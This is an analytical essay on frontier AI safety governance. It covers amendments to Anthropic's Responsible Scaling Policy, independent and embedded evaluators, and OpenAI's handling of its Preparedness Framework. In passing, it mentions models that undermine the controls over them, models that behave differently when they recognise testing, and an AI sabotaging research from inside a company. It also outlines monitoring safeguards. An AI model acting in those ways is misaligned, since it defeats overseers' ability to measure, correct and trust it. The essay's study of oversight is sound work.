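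Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when two conditions hold. The company must have concluded that a model covered by the report crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and the report's public version must be "significantly redacted", meaning that it omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that the public version is significantly redacted.

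This makes some sense, because readers who can see all the important evidence have less need of a reviewer. But the first condition concerns only automated AI research, so Anthropic could publish a heavily redacted report on a model that raised serious concerns about biological weapons, and the policy would not automatically require an outsider to read the full version.

Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an external review of any risk report, in public or in private. Williams and Freund had criticised the narrow conditions the month before, and this change partly addresses their criticism. People outside management can now order a review, though they have to choose to do so.

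When a mandatory review does happen, the terms are fairly demanding. The reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the Trust must approve their selection. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether its redactions were reasonable.

In February Anthropic said that its models did not yet require such a review but that it was already running pilots. METR later reviewed parts of the reports. Anthropic has therefore done more than it promised, but it could stop the voluntary reviews without breaking a promise.

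About once a year, an outside party also assesses whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer might find that a report was late or that the company failed to brief the Trust. But the review does not cover "substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could follow every step, reach a reckless conclusion and still pass. The policy does not commit Anthropic to publishing the result.

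Anthropic's employees can see much more than any of these outsiders. The company promises to share the unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, the promise covered all staff with regular clearance, who now receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information was sensitive enough to need tighter control as the company grew. The change is a reasonable security measure, but it leaves fewer people who could notice if the public version were misleading.

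Anthropic's staff can report suspected violations anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not answer to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one board member must receive it. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a company, to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

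People inside Anthropic may be able to see a violation that no one outside can. If the company substantiates a complaint and finds a material safety risk, it must tell the board but only "may" tell the public.

### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the July attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. A model can do damage while its developer is still using it internally. The risk also depends on the developer's controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and testers cannot learn about those controls from the model alone. Some models may also recognise that they are being tested, which makes their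 behaviour less informative.

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding independent evaluators within the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access".

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

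Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators:

| Level | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge publicly | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

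Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. These terms followed a dispute over what evaluators could publish. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over publication because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. SecureBio has much less freedom than METR. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and publication rights afterwards.

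OpenAI started a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may receive source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training), depending on what each evaluation needs. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish findings.

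Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them, or their successors, under control. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that explanation, readers might assume that Apollo found no problems in places where it was not allowed to look.

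Critics say this falls short of what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee approaches Apollo's team without OpenAI having approved that employee in advance, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

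OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's programme and its choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not fulfil Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented it as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in late September, and did not mention the pledge Altman had made earlier that month. The programme may well satisfy the Accord, in which case OpenAI can point to a weaker promise it has kept while leaving the stronger one unfulfilled.

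The critics have the stronger argument about access. An employee who could not read company messages or talk freely to colleagues would struggle to do most jobs. But "employee-like" has no fixed meaning, and OpenAI can reasonably describe a first phase as incomplete. Anthropic also withholds important information from METR, though its standard is more useful because it names a specific group of employees, its own risk assessment teams, whose access METR's should roughly match.

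### Who can check the evaluators?

On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that this work began before the embedded programme and was separate from it. The evaluators were free to share their broadest conclusions about risk in the report, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

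McCandlish said that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. Anthropic has also pointed out that some safety information could help malicious actors.

Brinsa complains that "the public got the verdict without the evidence", and McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. A person familiar with earlier negotiations told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect as a trade secret can also be important for judging its models' risks. A method that makes research much faster fits both descriptions. Anthropic would have a commercial reason to hide such a method even if publishing it posed no danger, so an outsider cannot tell how much the safety argument influenced the decision.

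METR was at least allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the hidden material. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still cannot check the conclusions, but they can see how much they are relying on METR's word.

How much outsiders can trust METR's word depends on its independence. Anthropic believes that evaluators should not hold equity in the companies they evaluate. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which experts told Reuters is a concern, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to be lenient. METR doesn't seem to have been especially lenient so far, since it thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold.

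## What do board approval and a published change log guarantee?

A company can escape any promise in its safety framework by amending the framework, so the rules for amending it matter. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists an update process as one of the features these frameworks share.

Anthropic needs its board's approval to amend the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and it must publish what it changed. Management therefore can't rewrite the policy alone or in secret. But the company can still weaken it, and has sometimes done so.

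### How Anthropic amends its policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change.
2. The board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
3. The board decides whether to approve the change.
4. Anthropic publishes the new version on or before the day it takes effect, and records the differences in a change log.

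The officer who helps propose amendments also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". If a rule becomes inconvenient, the same person can read it narrowly or suggest replacing it.

The board's vote does constrain the two executives. They have to persuade other people, and directors who approve a reckless change risk their own reputations. But the policy requires no special majority, and the directors run the company that would gain from a looser rule. In the earlier test, board approval raises A, the difficulty of amending, by roughly the effort of convincing colleagues.

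Anthropic also doesn't have to give advance notice of a change. It can publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so staff and outsiders may not get a chance to object until the rule has already changed. Without a delay of the kind Kydland and Prescott proposed, the company gets the full benefit of the change.

Step 2 requires the board only to consult the Trust, which is much weaker than requiring the Trust's consent. Suppose the board wants to relax a testing requirement and the Trust objects. The board can listen to the objection and approve the change anyway, whereas a consent requirement would let the Trust block it. The English Crown's lenders would likewise have been much less safe after 1688 if the king had only needed to ask for Parliament's opinion.

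The directors may still take the Trust's opinion seriously, because the Trust can elect most of them. But replacing directors is a slow and drastic way to object to one amendment.

### Where the Trust can refuse

The Trust can veto two kinds of decision. One is the choice of external reviewers for Anthropic's risk reports, for which Anthropic must consult the board and get the Trust's approval, a reversal of the two bodies' usual roles.

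The other veto covers some of the risk reports. Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report and then share it with the board and the Trust. But the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report if a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is an argument that a company's own models add relatively little danger, given the danger that other companies' models pose anyway. For example, Anthropic might conclude that AI systems like its own have made biological attacks much more likely, but that releasing its new model would barely change the odds because a rival already sells an equally capable one.

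A veto makes sense here, because almost any company in a race can argue that its rivals would do the same harm without it. But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument played a "major role". The executives approving the report would presumably make that judgement first, and they could describe the argument as secondary.

Both vetoes are also weak in a more basic way, because they are part of the RSP, which the board can amend after merely consulting the Trust. The procedure would therefore let the board remove the Trust's veto even if the Trust objected, and publish the new text the same day. That would be conspicuous, and the Trust might respond by electing different directors.

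### From version 1.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026. Until the 2026 rewrite, it relied on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards that get stricter as the number rises. The table sorts the main changes by their effect, which Anthropic's change log does not do.

| Version | Tightened or added | Loosened or removed | Clarified or redefined |
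|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | First version | | |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Threshold for AI that greatly advances AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards; more outside expert input | Time between full tests doubled to six months; fewer fixed testing rules; ability to replicate autonomously no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically | "ASL" now means a set of safeguards and no longer also a type of model |
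| 2.1, March 2025 | Threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Threshold for AI research split in two |
| 2.2, May 2025 | | More kinds of insider excluded from the ASL-3 security standard | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports; a public roadmap of safety goals | Promise to pause whatever rivals do | Fixed lists of future safeguards replaced by a demand for strong safety arguments |
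| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | | | Threshold for AI research; Anthropic's freedom to pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Trust can request external reviews, approves reviewers and gets regular briefings | | |
| 3.3, May 2026 | | | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; rules for reports on individual models |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose every redaction in a public risk report | Full reports go to at least 200 staff instead of everyone with regular clearance; reports can describe the position up to 30 days before publication | Threshold for AI research; several reviewers can share one external review |

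Some changes make a policy stricter in one way and looser in another. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy relied on tests specified in advance. Under version 2.0, the company had to make the case that a model was well short of a dangerous threshold, which gave it a heavier burden of proof but more freedom to choose the evidence. Anthropic's reasons were that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

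The amendment rule also covers less than it used to. Version 2.0 of the policy replaced detailed ASL-3 safeguards with broader requirements about what the safeguards must achieve. Anthropic described its detailed plans on a web page and called the descriptions "non-binding". Version 3.0 went further by putting many of Anthropic's plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals the company says are "not hard commitments". Anthropic must share the roadmap with the board and the Trust, but the policy doesn't require them to approve changes to it.

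The roadmap has other constraints. Anthropic keeps old versions online, reports missed goals, and has promised to try not to lower a goal just because it failed to reach it. In April 2026 it replaced one goal with more detailed ones because it had already met the original, which is a good reason. Still, the text that board approval protects now has fewer specific promises about future safeguards.

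### When a redefinition moves the threshold

Companies can loosen a rule without deleting it by redefining the condition that triggers it. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had a threshold for models that could "significantly help" people make novel chemical or biological weapons with the potential for damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. According to the change log for version 3.3, Anthropic revised this threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers can't tell from that description whether the revision made the threshold easier or harder to reach.

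The new wording seems to make the threshold broader in one respect and harder to meet in another. Damage comparable to that of COVID-19 is now enough, so the threshold covers some weapons that the old one did not. But the model must now be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, which is harder than giving significant help. A reader has to compare the two texts to find this out, and would need to know a lot about biology to judge which change matters more.

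Under version 3.1, the threshold for automated AI research required progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 also required it to be twice the fastest rate the company had seen, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much. Suppose progress had been 10 units a year and would have fallen to 5 without AI tools, but the tools kept it at 10. That would satisfy the old doubling condition, because 10 is twice 5, but fail the new one, which would require 20.

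The same part of the definition used to require only that continuing the trend "could" lead to even faster progress, but in version 3.4 this must seem "likely". Both changes make the threshold harder to reach.

Anthropic explained the first of them quite fully in its log. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and steady progress might stay steady if a slowdown from other causes kept offsetting AI's contribution. The argument is reasonable, but the change came about four months before METR's estimate of a rough doubling, so the exact meaning of "double" soon mattered a good deal. Readers can confirm that order of events from the log, but they can't tell whether the company would have made the same change if the threshold had still been far away.

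### The promise that version 2.1 dropped

Anthropic originally committed to define the tests for each safety level before it developed models at the level below. For example, it would have had to decide how to recognise a model that needed ASL-4 safeguards by the time it had models that needed ASL-3.

Writing a test years early helps with time inconsistency because the company doesn't yet know which result would be convenient. If it waits until a model is nearly ready, it may know roughly how the model will perform, and a strict test could delay a valuable release.

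Version 2.1 dropped the commitment in March 2025. In the log, Anthropic said that dangerous capabilities do not naturally come in discrete levels, so defining each level's tests in advance would add unnecessary complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of safeguards.

The explanation is plausible, and the same version added a threshold. A model might become dangerous in biology long before it could automate research, so a single "next level" would be somewhat artificial. But the new promise is weaker. The old one required Anthropic to define tests by a certain point, so a failure would have been fairly easy to identify. Now Anthropic can reconsider the list, change nothing and still keep the promise. It could have dropped the numbered levels and still committed to defining the tests for each threshold before any model came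 close to it.

Anthropic records its amendments in two places. In the log at the end of the policy, it states that it decided not to maintain the old commitment. In the summary on its web page, it describes version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentions the new promise but not the old one, so someone who read only the web page would not have learned that Anthropic had dropped a commitment.

### The security standard that version 2.2 narrowed

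The ASL-3 security standard concerns theft, especially of model weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

No company can stop every thief, so the standard excludes some. Before May 2025, the only insiders it excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a highly skilled engineer secretly working for a foreign intelligence service. On 14 May, version 2.2 extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic could then meet the standard without protecting its models from a skilled engineer who wanted to sell them, or from a less skilled employee being blackmailed by a foreign government.

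Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard eight days before first having to meet it. It activated the ASL-3 protections on 22 May, when it released Claude Opus 4.

The log gives Anthropic's reasons. The biological threat it was considering involved many people using an unguarded model. They were more likely to get one by finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than by stealing the weights, which few employees could do anyway. For automated AI research, the main danger was that an AI system would sabotage the company's work from inside, which doesn't require theft.

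These reasons have some force, but the first is incomplete. One insider who stole the weights and put them online would give everyone access to a model without safeguards. The small number of employees capable of doing this makes it less likely but doesn't limit the damage.

The timing has two natural explanations. Engineers often learn what a standard requires only when they implement it, and they may have concluded that this part was excessive. Or Anthropic may have been unable to meet the standard in time and changed it so that it could release the model. The log entry would be the same in either case, so an outsider could tell the two explanations apart only with evidence from inside the company, such as an earlier assessment of whether its security met the old wording.

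A company gains the most from escaping a promise like this just before a major release, and amending this one required changing one footnote.

### The shortfalls Anthropic reported in 2024

When it published version 2.0 in October 2024, Anthropic disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of the first version:

- It had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
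- It had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading of the text required.
- Some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one domain, it had not designed its evaluations to establish the required safety buffer. The buffer was supposed to ensure that a test would give a warning well before further scaling made a model dangerous.

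Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The three-day delay was trivial, but the missing techniques are more worrying because a test that doesn't draw out a model's full ability can make a dangerous model look safe. The company said it had disclosed these limitations in an internal report, thought a serious underestimate unlikely, and had begun tracking such gaps.

Outsiders would have struggled to discover most of this, so Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it. The disclosure is also some evidence that the company was checking its own compliance carefully.

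But Anthropic's remedy was partly to change the rules. It responded to the three-day delay by doubling the interval to six months, resolved the ambiguity about autonomy tests in the new text, and amended the policy to reflect the difficulty of predicting a buffer. It concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and a better way to track compliance. It argued that testing every three months had forced its teams to put frequency ahead of thorough work, which may be right. Even so, readers would find fewer violations of the later policy partly because it required less.

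### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has a different process for changing its equivalent policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and then the chief executive or a designee decides. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members and can make decisions without the group's participation.

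OpenAI's management can change the policy without the board's prior approval, and the change stands unless the board reverses it. This is a weaker check than Anthropic's, where the old policy stays in force unless the directors approve the change.

OpenAI publishes a change log for its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the April version as having a sharper focus and stronger requirements, but the log's twelve entries also include several things the company gave up. It stopped tracking persuasion as a category under the framework, and it made safety drills a lower priority in favour of continuous testing. OpenAI may also adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, a provision the log presents as a clarification.

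OpenAI made three statements about keeping the framework current:

| Statement in the April 2025 text | How firm it was | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| It would review and "potentially update" the framework at least once a year | A promise to review, not to change anything | No new version by September 2026; a review could have taken place without one |
| It expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical capability | An expectation | It designated a model as Critical without having done so |
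| Until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, it would halt further development | A firm condition, but one that doesn't define the standard | It paused some work, continued some, and described new safeguards in blog posts |

"Critical" is the framework's highest level. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that its model Astra might have reached this level.

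Eleven days later, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the rewriting was already under way. OpenAI had also paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Many tasks involving Astra remained paused, but some training and evaluation continued under the new controls.

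OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and argued that its safeguards were sufficient for release under the framework. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

That month, the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that the April 2025 text was still in force. It was so out of date that it mentioned neither OpenAI's new corporate structure nor the Safety and Security Committee's power to stop a release. The group credited OpenAI with recognising the problem in August, but objected that the company was improvising safeguards for a Critical model when it should have been applying standards written in advance.

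OpenAI plainly didn't do what it had said it expected to do. It is less clear whether it also broke the rule about halting development. The company can reply that it had specified safeguards in its August post, and that the rule doesn't require them to appear in the framework itself. Those safeguards were fairly detailed, and included stronger isolation from the internet and a monitoring system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff could not rule out a false alarm in another 30 minutes, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

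Nobody outside OpenAI could compare these measures with an earlier standard, because the company had never written one. In August, it decided both what safeguards a Critical model required and whether Astra had them. A rule that a company must halt until it specifies safeguards gives little protection if the company can end the halt by publishing whatever specification it chooses.

OpenAI has since published more about its practices. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September, set out early guidelines for structured safety arguments during training, and the company wrote that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". On 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and then to the public. It also described training frontier models with no live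 access to the internet.

These practices seem stricter than the ones OpenAI had in the spring. But a blog post has no amendment procedure. If OpenAI later relaxes a practice it has described only in a post, the Preparedness Framework's rules on review and decision-making do not clearly apply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, does at least state that the Preparedness Framework will continue.

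### What a change log adds

A log is most useful for changes that few people would otherwise notice. Google's AI Principles are a good comparison. In 2018, after employees protested against the company's work on a Pentagon drone project, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons. In February 2025 it replaced the principles with a version that had no such list and referred instead to human oversight and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika defended the company's approach in a blog post that cited global competition for AI leadership.

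Journalists noticed the missing pledge almost immediately. The principles were short and famous, and anyone could compare the old text with the new one. The public would have learned little more from an itemised log. A log also would not have prevented the change, which Google was free to make.

Hardly anyone would have noticed a changed footnote about insiders in Anthropic's security standard. The easiest way to find such changes is to read a redline, a copy that marks every insertion and deletion. In May 2026, Anthropic's web page listed redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite might be nearly unreadable, but version 2.1 wasn't a complete rewrite. Anthropic keeps all the old versions online, so readers can compare them themselves. Without those copies, they would have to trust the company's summary of its changes.

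A log may also discourage some changes by making them embarrassing, but only if people read it, which becomes less likely as amendments multiply. Anthropic took almost 13 months to make its first revision, then issued five versions in the four and a half months from February to July 2026. Some of these tightened the policy, and a company that is learning quickly should revise its rules. But a reader who checks each small change may lose track of how far the policy has moved in total.

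A log reliably dates each change and exposes it to criticism. It lets outsiders see that Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before activating it, or that OpenAI's text was 17 months old when Astra reached the Critical level. Someone else has to judge whether a change was justified, and under Anthropic's rule that judgement can come too late to matter. If Anthropic consulted the Trust, won a board vote and recorded the change honestly in the log, it could weaken the policy without breaking any promise it has made about how the policy changes.

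## Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause, and can a promise depend on rivals?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the best-known promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023 it had said that it would stop training or releasing stronger models if its safeguards fell behind them. Under version 3.0, it has to stop only in situations that depend on its competitors. Anthropic made the change through its normal amendment procedure. People disagree about whether it should have made the change, and whether it had led people to expect that it never would.

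### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic classified its model at the time, Claude 2, as ASL-2, the second of its AI Safety Levels. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training, delay releases, or both "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures for a model's level.

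Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, so that it would know when to stop. It wanted the tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If the danger begins at 600 units, the warning should come at 100. A model that shows no warning signs at 99 units would be tested again by 396, well short of 600.

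If a warning came before the ASL-3 safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to stop training and investigate. If it decided the test had been too sensitive, it could write a better one, but it had to amend the policy before continuing. If the model was close to ASL-3, Anthropic could not resume training until that level's security measures were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the model's weights and consider deleting them.

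Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had. This was one of the policy's more useful parts, since a company that can't survive three months without a new model will probably find a reason to resume. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter within a year or two. In a footnote, it said it might lower a model's level if defences improved, but not because other companies' models were just as dangerous, since that could start a "race to the bottom".

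### How the exception grew

The 2023 policy had an escape clause. Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help prevent the catastrophe. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as it could.

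Version 2.0, of October 2024, made the exception much wider. As Williams and Freund point out, it now applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, and would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. An ordinary competitor could now be enough to trigger the exception, which had previously required something like a rogue state.

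This clause was in a footnote. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

The main text still set strict requirements. Anthropic could use interim measures, such as blocking some of a model's answers, if they gave the same level of assurance as the ASL-3 safeguards. If those measures fell short, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until it had met the ASL-3 security standard.

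METR, which helped develop policies of this kind, had already suggested in 2023 that they include an exception for reckless competitors. It wanted any developer that used the exception to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

### What version 3.0 changed

| | Until February 2026 | Under version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Required if the safeguards for a model's level were not ready | Required only in some situations that depend on competitors |
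| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required, whatever competitors do |
| Protecting model weights from hostile states | Expected for more dangerous models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Anthropic would explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level | Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong safety argument, and promises to pursue its own roadmap goals |
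| Public reporting | Reports on models' capabilities and safeguards | Regular reports on overall risk, covering some models used only inside the company |
| Competitors' better safeguards | No promise to match them | A promise to try, if the cost is similar |

Anthropic weakened its promise of stronger safeguards later, without weakening any it already had in place. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. The old policy started from a high standard that Anthropic could lower if competitors didn't match it. The new one starts from a lower standard, which Anthropic will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

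The difference matters most when competitors disclose almost nothing about their safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have kept the high standard unless it had reason to think a competitor was dangerous. Under the new policy, it can stay at the lower standard until it has evidence that competitors are careful or far behind. AI companies are secretive about their strongest models, so Anthropic will often lack such evidence.

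### Would a lone pause make the world safer?

Anthropic mainly argues that the public's safety depends on every developer. It says that if one company pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers will set the pace and the company that paused will lose its ability to do useful safety research.

The argument needs more than the fact that every developer contributes to the risk. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is:

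1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵ ≈ 9.6%

If one company stops, four remain and the chance falls to about 7.8%. A lone pause therefore helps unless it raises the risk from the other companies enough to cancel the benefit. Here, the risk from each of the other four would have to rise from 2% to about 2.5%. These figures are invented, but the real disagreement is about how a pause would affect the risk from the other companies.

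Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, expects the effect to be large. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity and find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also doubts that a pause would work as a warning. He argues that in the political climate of early 2026, a company that stopped and raised the alarm would look deluded. He thinks a company in a strong position is better placed to propose that everyone slow down.

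Williams and Freund are more hopeful about a pause as a signal. They think it would show that Anthropic took the risks seriously and could prompt action on the collective problem. They expect much less reaction if the company reports that the risk is unacceptable and releases the model anyway. Neither side has much evidence, but a pause would be costly, which is a good reason to think people would notice it.

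Mowshowitz worries in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company can almost always point to a more careless competitor. In the example above, each of the five companies could say that its own pause would remove less than 2 of the 9.6 percentage points. If they all reason this way, none pauses. Other critics add that a careful company may not stay careful. If Anthropic takes the same risks as the least careful developer to keep up, it has less claim to be the careful one.

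Mowshowitz also notes that the 2024 clause let Anthropic follow a dangerous competitor over a threshold, whereas version 3.0 lets Anthropic cross first. This seems the best objection to the collective-action argument, because the old policy already had an exception for the case where someone else went ahead. Even in July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it could have kept the promise until a competitor crossed a threshold.

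Williams and Freund reply that relying on the escape clause would have rewarded Anthropic for claiming that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. That is true, but version 3.0 doesn't remove that incentive. Anthropic can still use a marginal-risk argument to justify going ahead, provided the board and the Trust approve any report that relies heavily on it.

If the problem is collective, Anthropic has a strong reason to campaign for rules that bind everyone. Williams and Freund think it did less than its own reasoning called for. Mowshowitz complains that its leaders rarely said publicly how bad the situation was. Anthropic blamed slow government action and a political climate that favoured competitiveness, and said it would keep making the case.

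### When the safeguards are out of reach

Anthropic could meet the ASL-3 standard by itself and at reasonable cost, but it doubted that it could do the same for higher levels. It cited the research organisation RAND, whose strictest security standard, SL5, is meant to stop the most capable state attackers. RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

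Karnofsky says Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the models against state-backed attackers by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that progress would slow just as much. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected that option because doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose.

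The problem with this argument is that Anthropic had promised to pause in exactly these circumstances. A promise to stop if the safeguards aren't ready is most useful when those safeguards are very hard to build. Showing that they can't be ready in time explains why the promise had become hard to keep, but it doesn't show that people would be safe without it.

The RAND quotation also can't explain all of Anthropic's retreat, because it concerns SL5. The next standard down, SL4, became a recommendation to the industry too, and Williams and Freund describe it as protection against theft by states. SL4 may also be too expensive for one company, but that is a weaker claim than saying it is impossible.

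Karnofsky also argues that a difficult target can motivate staff if it is achievable. The old policy pressed many teams to make Claude resist jailbreaks, which was ambitious but possible, and he doubts that they would have achieved as much without that pressure. He thinks impossible targets distort priorities because people spend their time arguing about what the rule means. Version 3.0 therefore puts achievable goals in a public roadmap.

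This is plausible, but the success came under a policy that made the safeguards a condition of releasing models, whereas a missed roadmap goal only has to be reported. Mowshowitz doubts that the embarrassment of reporting a miss will be enough, and fears that a company that never has to stop will invest less in precautions. Williams and Freund suggest promises that Anthropic could have kept on its own, such as minimum staffing or spending for the roadmap's goals, or a board vote before releasing models above a certain capability.

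### Thresholds that a company would rather not cross

Karnofsky thought the company's reasons to avoid declaring a threshold crossed were damaging its risk assessments. He preferred reports that only describe the danger, because people can write them more honestly when the conclusion doesn't automatically carry a huge penalty.

The old policy had some protection against this. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was well short of a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it, and it applied the ASL-3 safeguards on that basis in May 2025. The evidence that followed was ambiguous, and Karnofsky concluded from it that there was no single line at which a developer could both see the danger and convince everyone else of it.

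The episode suggests that a cautious rule can make a company act before it has proof. But the ASL-3 safeguards were manageable, so the episode doesn't show whether Anthropic would have been equally strict with itself if the result had been a two-year pause.

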